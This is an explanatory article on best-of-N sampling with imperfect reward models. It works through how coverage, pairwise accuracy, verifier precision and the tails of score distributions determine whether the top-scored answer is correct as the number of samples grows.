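# Best-of-N sampling with imperfect reward models: when the selected answer is correct

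## What is best-of-N sampling, and how is a reward model imperfect?

Best-of-N sampling uses extra computation to get a better answer from a language model without changing the model. A language model produces text by drawing each next piece at random from probabilities it computes, so it may solve a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time. In best-of-N, the language model (the *base model*) writes N solutions independently, a *reward model* gives each one a score meant to reflect its quality, and the user receives the answer from the highest-scoring solution. Whether that answer is right depends on whether any of the N solutions is correct and whether the reward model scores a correct one highest. Most of the difficulty of the subject comes from the mistakes reward models make.

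Generating candidates and ranking them with a separate model predates today's language models. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trace the idea to a 2005 paper by Charniak and Johnson. The name "best-of-N" was in use by the time of *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which sampled between 8 and 512 summaries of a text and kept the one that a model trained on human comparisons scored highest. *WebGPT* (2021) applied the method to long answers researched on the web, and people preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer 68% of the time. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, brought it to mathematics, sampling 100 solutions per problem. Today, the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques, according to Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement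 Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers also use the same procedure to filter training data, fine-tuning a model only on the top-scored samples. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), for instance, describes a filter that combines a check of the final answer, a critic model's score and agreement among samples.

### One question, followed through

In one example from Cobbe and colleagues, Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. How much does Jeff get? The money splits into five equal shares of 20 dollars, and Jeff gets four of them, so the answer is 80. Suppose N is 5 and the base model writes the following solutions.

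| Sample | Reasoning | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brad gets x, Jeff 4x; 5x = 100, so x = 20 | 80 | 0.74 |
| 2 | Brad gets x, Jeff 4x; 5x = 100, so x = 25 | 100 | 0.31 |
| 3 | Brad gets 100, so Jeff gets 4 × 100 | 400 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 100 / 5 = 20 per share, and Jeff has four shares | 80 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 100 / 4 = 25 | 25 | 0.22 |

The mistakes in samples 2 and 3 come from models that Cobbe and colleagues trained; sample 5 and all the scores are invented for illustration. The *final answer* is the short result at the end of a solution, and many solutions can share one. A simple program can extract it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, took the first number after the words "The answer is". Best-of-5 returns 400, the final answer of the sample with the highest score, 0.82. On this same question, Cobbe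 and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter verifier also chose a solution ending in 400, while their 175-billion-parameter verifier chose one ending in 80.

*Plurality voting* would have selected the correct answer here. It ignores the scores and returns the most common final answer, which in the table is 80, with two samples out of five. Wang and colleagues introduced it for language models under the name self-consistency; others call it majority voting, although no majority is necessary. They argued that different ways of thinking often lead to the same correct answer, whereas faulty solutions tend to make different mistakes and so agree less. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, on grade-school problems to 74.4%, from 56.5% for a baseline that takes the most probable next piece of text at every step. Voting needs no reward model,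 but it does need final answers that can match. It fails when the most common answer is wrong, and in those cases a good reward model could pick out a correct solution that few samples reach.

### Measuring success

On a given question, *p* is the probability that a single sample from the base model is correct. A method's *success probability* is the probability that it returns the correct answer to that question, and its *accuracy* is its average success probability over all the questions in a benchmark. A method that takes one sample has success probability *p*.

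*Coverage* is the share of questions for which at least one of the N samples is correct. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, showed that it keeps rising as N grows over four orders of magnitude. For a single question it has a simple formula. One sample is wrong with probability 1 − p, all N of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, and so at least one is correct with probability

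1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.3, ten samples give 97% coverage. The formula applies to each question separately, and it gives badly wrong results with a benchmark's average p. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten samples would give 96% coverage. Using each problem's measured rate gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. One therefore has to compute coverage for each question first and then average.

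Coverage is an upper bound on the accuracy of any method that returns one of the sampled answers, because a method cannot select a correct answer that was never sampled. Actual accuracy can be much lower. On MATH, with the same small model, Iyengar reports coverage of 98% at large N while plurality voting stays near 43%. The probability of success is the probability that a correct sample exists times the probability that the method selects a correct one when it does. Drawing more samples reliably raises only the first factor, while the second depends on the quality of the scores.

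### What the score measures

Developers train reward models on several kinds of data, and the kind matters for what a high score means.

For chat models the usual material is human preference. People see two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer, and the developer fits a model whose scores reproduce these choices. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers answer i to answer j with probability

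σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)),

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. Training adjusts the model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, such data can only determine differences between scores: adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A score of 3.1 has no meaning on its own, then, and is certainly not a probability of being correct. Best-of-N can live with this, because it uses only the ranking.

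When questions have checkable answers, developers can train reward models directly on correctness. Cobbe and colleagues drew 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a verifier to predict the mark. Lambert classifies such models as *outcome reward models*. Montgomery and colleagues turned the same sort of labels into comparisons, training their model to score every correct response to a problem above every incorrect one. They discarded problems whose ten responses were all right or all wrong, since these provide no such comparisons. A *process reward model* learns from labels that mark each step of a solution as correct, neutral or incorrect. Ranking whole solutions then requires combining the step scores into one number, such as their mean or minimum.

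None of these targets is quite the same as correctness. Liu and colleagues call human preferences "noisy, subjective, and heterogeneous". Labels based on outcomes come closer, but Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning gets the same label as a sound one. A more serious problem is that a model can learn the wrong thing even from good labels. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and Wang (2025) found that removing the problem statement from the input of several leading reward models hardly changed their scores, while changing numbers or disrupting the flow of the reasoning changed them considerably. They conclude that these models mainly assess whether a solution is internally consistent. Such a model would miss the kind of error in Sample 3 of the table, where the multiplication is right and the conclusion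 follows, but the solution wrongly states that Brad gets 100 dollars.

Such mistakes are also correlated across judges, so a second judge can't be relied on to correct the first one's errors. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

### Scores and verdicts

Some checkers, here called *verifiers*, accept or reject a sample instead of scoring it. For example, a set of unit tests accepts or rejects a candidate program after running it on chosen inputs. A verifier's *true positive rate* τ is the probability that it accepts a correct sample, and its *false positive rate* f is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Suppose each sample is correct with probability p = 0.3, and the verifier has τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1. Out of 100 samples, on average 30 are correct, of which the verifier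 accepts 27, and 70 are wrong, of which it accepts 7. A sample picked at random from the 34 accepted is correct with probability 27/34, or about 79%.

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish programmatic checks of this kind from learned evaluators, which they call proxies. The distinction is useful but not absolute, because tests that cover only some inputs also accept wrong programs. For selection, it matters more in practice whether the evaluator gives a verdict or a score. A verdict leaves all accepted samples tied, so the method must choose among them at random or by another rule, while a score ranks them. Accepting every sample above a threshold turns scores into verdicts, and lowering the threshold can only raise τ and f or leave them unchanged. Best-of-N uses no threshold and depends only on the very top of the ranking, so a reward model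 that separates right from wrong answers well on average may still do poorly there.

### Between a perfect and an uninformative reward model

*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) describes two extreme cases against which a reward model can be judged. In one, the reward model scores every correct sample higher than every wrong one. Best-of-N then succeeds whenever the batch contains a correct sample, so its success probability equals the coverage, 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows for any p above zero. Formal mathematics comes close to this case because a proof checker accepts only valid proofs. Brown and colleagues note that in such domains higher coverage directly improves performance.

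If the scores are unrelated to correctness, the top-scoring sample is in effect a random one from the batch, so it is correct with probability p. This probability is the same whether N is 2 or 10,000, so drawing more samples does not make the selected answer more likely to be correct.

Most reward models in use fall between the two. Rakhsha and colleagues tested one called ArmoRM on a question from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and estimated the probabilities from a pool of 1,400 samples from the base model, Qwen2.5-3B. A single sample was correct 30% of the time. At that rate coverage passes 99.9% with 20 samples, yet the success probability of best-of-N stayed below 80% even for large N. Results on whole benchmarks are similar. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, Montgomery and colleagues measured an accuracy of 51.9% for one sample, 60.8% for best-of-32,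 and 66.6% for a plurality vote among 32 samples. Their reward model had only 1.5 billion parameters against the base model's 32 billion, so we can't infer much from this comparison about stronger reward models. But it does show that choosing the answer with the top score can be less accurate than voting without a reward model, even when the reward model is informative. On a particular question, the success probability of best-of-N may even fall below p if a wrong solution regularly gets the highest score.

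### One run and many runs

The answer that best-of-N returns is random because the batch is random. Once the batch and its scores are fixed, the answer is determined, apart from ties. In the table above, the method returned 400 only because sample 3 happened to turn up; if the base model had instead written another solution ending in 80, the method would very likely have returned 80. A single run returns an answer that is either right or wrong, while the *selection distribution*, written π_N, gives the probability of each final answer over repeated runs with fresh batches. The success probability of best-of-N is the probability that π_N assigns to the correct answer. With N = 1 there is nothing to select, so π_1 is the base model's own distribution of answers.

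A benchmark accuracy does not show this randomness. An accuracy of 60% could mean that the method always solves 60% of the questions and never the rest, or that it solves every question in 60% of runs. Rakhsha and colleagues estimated the success probability of best-of-64 separately for 500 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. For about 175 of them, roughly a third, the probability was between 10% and 90%, so running the whole procedure again had a real chance of changing whether the selected answer was correct.

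The question about Jeff and Brad shows how such a distribution comes about. Suppose that the base model answers 80 half the time, 400 a tenth of the time, and other wrong answers the remaining 40% of the time, and that the reward model always ranks 400 first, 80 second and everything else below. Best-of-5 returns 400 whenever at least one of the five samples is 400, which has probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. It returns one of the other wrong answers only if all five samples are among them, which has probability 0.4⁵, or 1%. That leaves 58% for the correct answer, a little above p, which is 50%, and far below the coverage of 97%. A larger batch would soon lower the probability of a correct answer, because 400 would have more chances to appear. At N = 5, however, 80 is still the *mode* of π_5, meaning its most probable outcome.

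## What decides whether the top-scored answer is correct?

In the last example, the reward model always ranked the possible answers in the same order. Real scores vary between solutions, even those with the same final answer. Best-of-N returns the correct answer exactly when the highest score among the correct samples in the batch exceeds the highest score among the wrong ones. If the samples are all correct or all wrong, the scores don't affect whether the selected answer is correct. Ties are usually broken at random.

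Rakhsha and colleagues identify two influences on whether the top-scored answer is correct. The first is the number of samples of each kind, about Np correct and N(1 − p) wrong. The highest of many random scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few, so the larger group has an advantage even if the reward model scores both groups the same way. The second is how the scores are distributed for correct samples and for wrong ones. Rakhsha and colleagues expect both influences to be unfavourable on hard questions, where the base model writes fewer correct solutions and the reward model is less able to recognise them.

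If each sample is correct with probability p = 0.3 and N = 10, for instance, there are on average three correct samples and seven wrong ones. Choosing by uninformative scores gives a correct answer 30% of the time, so any improvement has to come from a difference between the score distributions of correct and wrong samples.

The actual number of correct samples varies from batch to batch. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, handle this by adding up the cases. Write P_N for the success probability of best-of-N, and s(k) for the probability that the top-scored sample is correct when exactly k of the N samples are. Then

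P_N = Σₖ C(N, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)^(N−k) · s(k),

where k runs from 0 to N, C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of N, and everything before s(k) is the probability of getting k correct samples. For large N, they show, s(k) at the typical value k ≈ Np is a good approximation to the whole sum, provided that s does not change sharply near that value. For very small N the sum is short enough to work out by hand.

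### From one sample to two

With N = 2, both samples are correct with probability p², and success is certain. Both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², and failure is certain. In the remaining cases, which have probability 2p(1 − p), there is one sample of each kind, and the method succeeds if the correct one scores higher. Let A be the probability that a random correct sample outscores a random wrong one, counting a tie as half. Then

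P₂ = p² + 2p(1 − p)A,

and subtracting P₁ = p gives

P₂ − P₁ = p(1 − p)(2A − 1).

Two samples therefore beat one exactly when A exceeds one half, as Yano and colleagues also state. The gain is largest at p = 0.5, where a perfect reward model adds 25 percentage points. It shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1, because the two samples are then nearly always both wrong or both right, so it rarely matters which one the reward model picks.

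Developers of reward models usually report A as pairwise accuracy. Statisticians know it as the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, which *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) uses as one of its measures of a verifier. For best-of-N, A has to be calculated from comparisons between answers to the same question. Iyengar calculated A for a language model that scored a coding agent's patches on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. It was 0.79 when patches were compared across issues, but 0.75 when they were compared within issues. Scores tended to be higher on issues that the agent solved more often, so comparing across issues gives the scorer credit for telling easy issues from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose among patches for a single issue.

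### Any number of samples

Iyengar also gives an exact formula for every N. Let H(y) be the probability that a new sample, right or wrong, scores at most y, and let Y be the score of a random correct sample. If no two samples ever tie,

P_N = N · p · E[H(Y)^(N−1)],

where E means the average over Y. To see where the factors come from, take one particular sample. It is correct with probability p. Given its score Y, the other N − 1 samples all score lower with probability H(Y)^(N−1), because the base model draws them independently. Any of the N samples could be the one at the top, and only one can be, so the N cases add up and give the factor N.

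The formula reproduces both extreme cases from the previous section. When scores are unrelated to correctness, H(Y) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average of H(Y)^(N−1) is 1/N and P_N equals p. When every correct sample outscores every wrong one, P_N equals the coverage.

Many evaluators give coarse scores, such as a rating from 1 to 10, and ties are then common. For this case Iyengar groups the samples by score level. Let R_b be the probability that a sample scores at level b or lower, and q_b the share of the samples at level b that are correct. With random choice among tied samples,

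P_N = Σ_b (R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N) · q_b,

where R_(b−1) is zero for the lowest level. R_b^N is the probability that all N samples are at level b or lower, so the difference in brackets is the probability that the best level in the batch is exactly b. Given that it is, the selected sample is correct with probability q_b.

Suppose that p = 0.3 and the reward model uses three levels.

| Level | Correct samples | Wrong samples | All samples | Share correct (q) |
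|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Low | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.125 |

A batch of four contains at least one high-scoring sample with probability 1 − 0.78⁴, or 0.63. Its top score is middle with probability 0.78⁴ − 0.48⁴, or 0.32, and low with probability 0.48⁴, or 0.05. The selected answer is then correct with probability 0.63 × 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.125, or about 0.53, compared with 0.30 for a single sample. With 16 samples the probability is 0.67, and it can never exceed 0.68, because a large batch almost certainly contains a high-scoring sample and 32% of high-scoring samples are wrong. Coverage at N = 16 is 99.7%, so nearly all the batches that fail still contain a correct sample.

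The same table shows how success depends on p when the score distributions stay the same. At N = 4, success falls from 0.53 to 0.21 on a harder question with p = 0.1 and rises to 0.82 on an easier one with p = 0.6. A reward model can therefore separate right answers from wrong ones equally well on two questions and still select a correct answer much less often on one of them.

In practice, one has to estimate P_N from samples with known correctness. The simplest way is to draw many batches of N samples and count how often the top-scored one is correct, but this is slow and noisy. *V-STaR* (2024), a paper on training verifiers, instead calculates the average over all possible batches from a fixed pool of M samples. A sample that scores higher than j others in the pool comes top in C(j, N − 1) of the C(M, N) possible batches. Adding up these counts for the correct samples and dividing by C(M,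 N) gives the estimate.

Ranked from highest to lowest score, the five solutions to the question about Jeff and Brad give the answers 400, 80, 80, 100 and 25. The correct answer is 80. Of the ten possible batches of two, the first 80 has the top score in three and the second in two, so the success rate is 50%, compared with 40% for a single sample. The rate falls to 40% for batches of three, 20% for batches of four, and zero for all five. The value of A for this pool is 2/3, since each correct solution outscores two of the three wrong ones. That is high enough for two samples to beat one, but best-of-5 still fails because one wrong solution has the highest score.

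### Why pairwise accuracy does not settle the matter

For N = 2, the formula depends on the average of H(Y), which equals p/2 + (1 − p)A, so p and the pairwise accuracy A determine the result. For N = 100, it depends on the average of H(Y)^99. A correct sample that outscores 99% of all samples contributes 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37, to this average, while one that outscores 90% contributes only about 0.00003. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how often correct samples score in the top few percent. But A gives equal weight to every comparison between a correct and a wrong sample, including comparisons between samples with middling scores that best-of-100 would almost never select.

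Reward models with the same A can therefore perform very differently. The next table compares three reward models with A = 0.76, again with p = 0.3. X is the reward model from the example above. Y gives the high score to a fifth of the wrong samples and a fifth of the correct ones. Z gives the high score only to correct samples, but almost half of the correct samples score low, as do all the wrong ones.

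| Reward model | Correct samples (high / middle / low) | Wrong samples (high / middle / low) | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 / 0.30 / 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.30 / 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Y | 0.20 / 0.65 / 0.15 | 0.20 / 0 / 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Z | 0.52 / 0 / 0.48 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.95 |

At N = 2, the three necessarily perform identically. At N = 16, Z almost always selects the correct answer, while Y does hardly better than taking a single sample. Y gives most wrong samples low scores, so its A is fairly high, but it gives a minority of them scores as high as any it assigns, and large batches nearly always contain at least one of these.

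An even simpler example uses the case Yano and colleagues favour, in which the scores of correct and wrong samples each follow a normal distribution. If the means are μ_c and μ_w and the standard deviations are σ_c and σ_w, the probability that a correct sample outscores a wrong one is A = Φ((μ_c − μ_w) / √(σ_c² + σ_w²)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Swapping the two standard deviations leaves A unchanged but changes which group produces the most extreme scores. With enough samples, the top score comes from the group with the larger spread. Iyengar's forecasts of best-of-N success on SWE-bench Verified were sensitive to these extremes. Replacing the measured extremes with those of a normal distribution turned a forecast that was 5 points too high into one that was 7 points too low.

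Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that perfect pairwise accuracy guarantees the best possible result from best-of-N sampling. If a reward model orders every pair of outputs correctly, the sample it scores highest in any batch is truly the best one there. No other reward model can select a better output from any batch, or do better on average. The size of the differences between scores doesn't affect which sample is selected, but it does matter in reinforcement learning. They also show that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs that the language model is likely to produce.

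The guarantee does not hold for nearly perfect reward models. Suppose that 1% of wrong samples outscore every correct one and the other 99% score below every correct one, so that A = 0.99. With p = 0.3, best-of-10 succeeds 91% of the time but best-of-100 only 50%, because half of all batches of 100 contain at least one of the high-scoring wrong samples.

Theoretical work on best-of-N still sometimes uses pairwise error. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) measures a reward model by how often it disagrees with the true reward about which of two base-model outputs is better. It does so because, when people supply only comparisons, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering. This is a good reason to judge rankings instead of scores, and best-of-N uses only the ranking anyway. But a small average error over typical outputs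 still allows serious errors among the top-scored ones. The ROC curve contains more information than the area under it. It plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the acceptance threshold falls, and results for large batches depend on the start of the curve, where the threshold is high and only a few samples pass. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) uses the curve and shows how it and the generator's coverage of good responses together determine how far a sampling method falls short of the optimum.

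### Do reward-model benchmarks predict best-of-N accuracy?

Many reward model benchmarks consist of pairs, one better response and one worse, and report the share of pairs that the model orders correctly. Newer benchmarks often include several worse responses per item and count a success only if the better response scores above all of them. *RMGAP* (2026), which uses four responses per item, calls this best-of-N accuracy and notes that it is stricter because one ranking error makes the whole item a failure. The difference depends on how the errors are spread across items. With three worse responses per item, a reward model that orders 90% of pairs correctly can rank the better response first on between 70% of items, if each error falls on a different item, and 90%, if the errors all fall on the same items.

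Reward models with similar pairwise accuracy can differ in best-of-N accuracy, which is how often they rank the best response first. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) reports both measures for reward models that judge responses about videos. R1-Reward and MM-RLHF-Reward have pairwise accuracies of 68.4% and 67.0%, but R1-Reward's best-of-N accuracy is 44.8% and MM-RLHF-Reward's is only 36.6%. Skywork-VL-Reward has slightly higher pairwise accuracy than IXC-2.5-Reward (74.4% vs. 74.0%) but lower best-of-N accuracy (46.7% vs. 48.7%).

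*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extensive test of whether a benchmark predicts results in actual use. Most of its items have one correct response and three wrong ones, so a random choice scores 25%. Such an item measures s(1) for N = 4 in the sum at the start of this section. It should therefore be more informative about best-of-N than a pair is, though it is still weak evidence of a correct sample's chances against 50 wrong ones. To test the benchmark, Malik and colleagues had a small model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual questions and instruction following, and had each of 113 reward models choose among them. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average performance of the responses they chose. An earlier benchmark paper,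 *RM-Bench* (2024), also found that reward models with higher scores brought larger gains from best-of-N in coding and mathematics.

The high correlation of 0.87 comes partly from the wide range of reward models in the test. Malik and colleagues list individual results for 17 of them, including three they deliberately spoiled by training on reversed preferences. The correlation works out to 0.92 across all 17, but 0.66 without those three. One of the spoiled models scored 42.0 on RewardBench 2 and 49.8 in best-of-16. Two ordinary models scored much higher on the benchmark (65.6 and 66.7) but about the same in best-of-16 (49.2 and 50.0). RewardBench 2 thus identifies bad reward models reliably, but when one decent model leads another by a few points, that is weak evidence that it will select better answers.

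The choice of base model also matters. Malik and colleagues first tried stronger generators but found them unsuitable, because so many of their 16 responses were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference. The factor p(1 − p) is small when most responses are correct. They therefore measured the correlation under conditions where a good reward model can help a lot. The correlation can be much weaker outside questions with right and wrong answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can recognise what suits a particular user, compared reward models' rankings on benchmarks with their rankings in best-of-N. The rank correlation was 0.26 for its own benchmark and 0.09 for each of two alternatives.

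Benchmark accuracy may also be a poor guide because RewardBench 2 draws responses from about 20 models, whereas best-of-N compares samples from one base model. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of outputs from a small language model and from other models, using a stronger reward model as the standard of quality. The reward model trained entirely on the small model's outputs correctly ordered 66.0% of pairs from that model and 63.0% of pairs from the others. The one trained entirely on other models' outputs correctly ordered 58.7% of the small model's pairs and 76.2% of the others'. Of the five, it had the highest accuracy on other models' outputs and the lowest on the small model's outputs, which are the ones it would have to rank in best-of-N.

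## What happens to accuracy as N grows without limit?

As N grows, the selected answer comes from an ever smaller fraction of samples, those with the highest reward model scores. Accuracy at large N depends on what proportion of those samples are correct. Verifiers that only accept or reject are the easiest case to analyze, because their behavior depends on the same few numbers at every N.

### The precision ceiling

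Suppose a method draws N samples, picks one at random from those the verifier accepts, and fails if the verifier accepts none. The verifier accepts a sample with probability g = τp + f(1 − p), where τ and f are its true and false positive rates. Iyengar shows that the success probability is exactly

(τp / g) · (1 − (1 − g)^N).

The second factor is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one sample, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first is the share of accepted samples that are correct, known as the verifier's precision, and N does not appear in it. Success therefore rises towards a ceiling of

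τp / (τp + f(1 − p)),

and more samples cannot raise it any further. With p = 0.3, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the ceiling is the 79% calculated earlier. One sample succeeds 27% of the time, four succeed 64%, eight 77% and sixteen 79%. From then on extra samples add almost nothing.

Expressed as odds, the ceiling is τ/f times p/(1 − p), the odds that a sample is correct before verification. The verifier in the example multiplies these odds by 9. A 99% ceiling at p = 0.3 would require a factor of 231, so a verifier with τ = 0.9 would have to accept fewer than 0.4% of wrong samples. On a hard question with p = 0.01, the original verifier has a ceiling of only 8%.

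A stronger base model raises p, but its mistakes can also be harder to catch. Iyengar found that 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. Taking a majority vote among several judges helps only if it increases the acceptance rate of correct answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones. On MATH-500, increasing the number of calls to a language-model judge from one to nine raised the acceptance rate of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it raised that of wrong answers by a larger factor, from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the ceiling fell on 61% of the problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls raised the ceiling on 86% of questions and raised the average ceiling from 57% to 64%.

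Some of the shortfall at small N comes from batches in which the verifier accepts nothing. Sampling one answer at a time until the verifier accepts one avoids this. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the accuracy of this procedure equals the verifier's precision and that it needs 1/g samples on average. In the example, it reaches 79% with an average of 2.9 samples, whereas a fixed batch of three reaches 57%. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* derives the same accuracy as a gain over a single sample. Its result, p + p(1 − p)(τ − f)/g, simplifies to τp/g.

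### The limit for scores

Let τ(x) be the probability that a reward model scores a correct sample above an acceptance threshold x, and f(x) the probability that it scores a wrong one above x. As x approaches the highest possible score, both probabilities usually shrink to zero, but their ratio τ(x)/f(x) can approach a limit c. This *tail ratio* is how many times as likely a correct sample is as a wrong one to exceed a very high score. Substituting c for τ/f in the precision ceiling gives cp/(1 − p + cp).

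Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the success probability of best-of-N tends to the same value. They compare the highest score a correct sample can get with the highest score a wrong one can get, and either score may be infinite.

- If the highest possible score is larger for wrong samples, success tends to 0.
- If it is larger for correct samples, success tends to 1.
- If the two are equal, both score distributions are continuous and strictly increasing, and the tail ratio is c, success tends to cp / (1 − p + cp).

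The value of c can be anything from zero, which gives a limit of 0, to infinity, which gives a limit of 1. For the question about Jeff and Brad, c is zero when the reward model always ranks 400 first.

The next table gives the limit for several tail ratios and three values of p.

| Tail ratio c | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
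| 2 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

If the tail ratio c is 1, accuracy approaches p, the accuracy of a single sample, as N grows, however well the reward model separates correct from incorrect samples at lower scores. On the MMLU-Pro question where a single sample was correct 30% of the time, best-of-N accuracy stayed below 80%, as it would if c were less than about 9.3.

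The proof in the third case replaces each sample's score x with the number f(x), whether the sample is right or wrong. Higher scores get smaller numbers, so the top-scored sample has the smallest number. For wrong samples, these numbers are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The smallest of n such numbers exceeds t/n with probability (1 − t/n)^n, which approaches e^−t as n grows, so the distribution of n times the smallest number approaches an exponential distribution with mean 1. A batch of N samples has about N(1 − p) wrong ones, so N times their smallest number behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate 1 − p.

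Suppose each sample is correct with probability p, and correct samples are c times as likely as wrong ones to exceed a very high score. Give each sample a number equal to the probability that a random wrong sample outscores it, so that the highest-scoring sample has the smallest number. Near zero, correct samples' numbers are c times as dense as wrong samples' numbers. About Np of the samples are correct and N(1 − p) are wrong. As N grows, the smallest number in each group, multiplied by N, behaves like an independent exponential waiting time, with rate cp for correct samples and 1 − p for wrong ones. Best-of-N succeeds if the correct group has the smaller of the two. The probability of this approaches the correct group's rate divided by the sum of both rates, or cp/(cp + 1 − p).

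Iyengar reaches the limit by a shorter argument. Let η(y) be the share of correct samples among those that score y. If the top score in the batch is y, the selected sample is correct with probability η(y), so P_N is the expected value of η at the top score. As N grows, the top score approaches the upper end of the range. If η approaches a value L there, so does P_N. L equals cp/(1 − p + cp), so for a given p, the tail ratio c determines L and vice versa.

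Iyengar's version also covers coarse scores, where the limit is the fraction of samples at the highest score level that are correct. The three reward models in the previous section have equal pairwise accuracy but different limits, because c at the highest level is 5 for X, 1 for Y and infinite for Z. The limits are 0.68, 0.30 and 1, respectively. Dorner and colleagues express the same quantity as the slope of the ROC curve at its starting point. They too find that best-of-N and sampling until acceptance have the same limit.

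### An example with exponential noise

Rakhsha and colleagues illustrate the limit with a true-or-false question. The reward is 1 for a correct sample and 0 for a wrong one, plus random noise that follows an exponential distribution with mean β. A wrong sample exceeds a score x with probability e^(−x/β). A correct sample starts 1 higher, so for x of at least 1 it exceeds x with probability e^(−(x−1)/β). The ratio is

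c = e^(1/β),

the same at every such x. With β = 1 and p = 0.3, c is 2.72 and the limit is 0.54. Halving the noise to β = 0.5 raises the limit to 0.76, and doubling it to β = 2 lowers it to 0.41.

Success gets to this limit very quickly. Every correct sample scores at least 1, and above 1 the share of correct samples no longer changes with the score. Best-of-N therefore succeeds as often as a verifier that accepts scores above 1, with τ = 1 and f = e^(−1/β). For β = 1 and p = 0.3 the formula for verifiers gives

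P_N = 0.54 · (1 − 0.44^N),

which is 0.43 at N = 2 and 0.52 at N = 4, and within a tenth of a percentage point of the limit at N = 8. Yet this reward model is quite good at comparing pairs: a correct sample outscores a wrong one 82% of the time.

### Four patterns of change with N

Yano and colleagues analyze the same competition using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest of many random draws. For most familiar distributions, the largest of n draws varies around a typical value by a typical amount, and both depend on n. The long-run result of best-of-N depends on the lead of the correct samples, which is their typical top score minus that of the wrong samples, divided by the amount by which top scores vary. This assumes that the two groups' top scores vary by comparable amounts. As n grows, the probability that the selected answer is correct tends to 1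 if the lead grows without bound, to 0 if it falls without bound, and to a value in between if it settles at a finite value.

Exponential noise produces the in-between result. The largest of n exponential draws with mean β lies near β ln n and varies by about β, whatever n is. With Np correct samples and N(1 − p) wrong ones, N cancels out of the lead, leaving

1/β + ln(p / (1 − p)).

Extreme-value theory gives a success probability of 1/(1 + e^(−lead)) in this case, which works out to the same cp/(1 − p + cp).

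If scores are normally distributed, the largest of n draws from a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ lies near μ + σ√(2 ln n) and varies by only about σ/√(2 ln n), which shrinks as n grows. If correct and wrong samples have the same standard deviation, any fixed difference between their means grows relative to this variation, so the top score eventually almost always comes from the group with the higher mean. If the standard deviations differ, the term σ√(2 ln n) eventually outweighs any difference between the means, and the top score almost always comes from the group with the larger standard deviation. Accuracy therefore approaches either 0 or 1 unless the two distributions are identical, in which case it stays in between.

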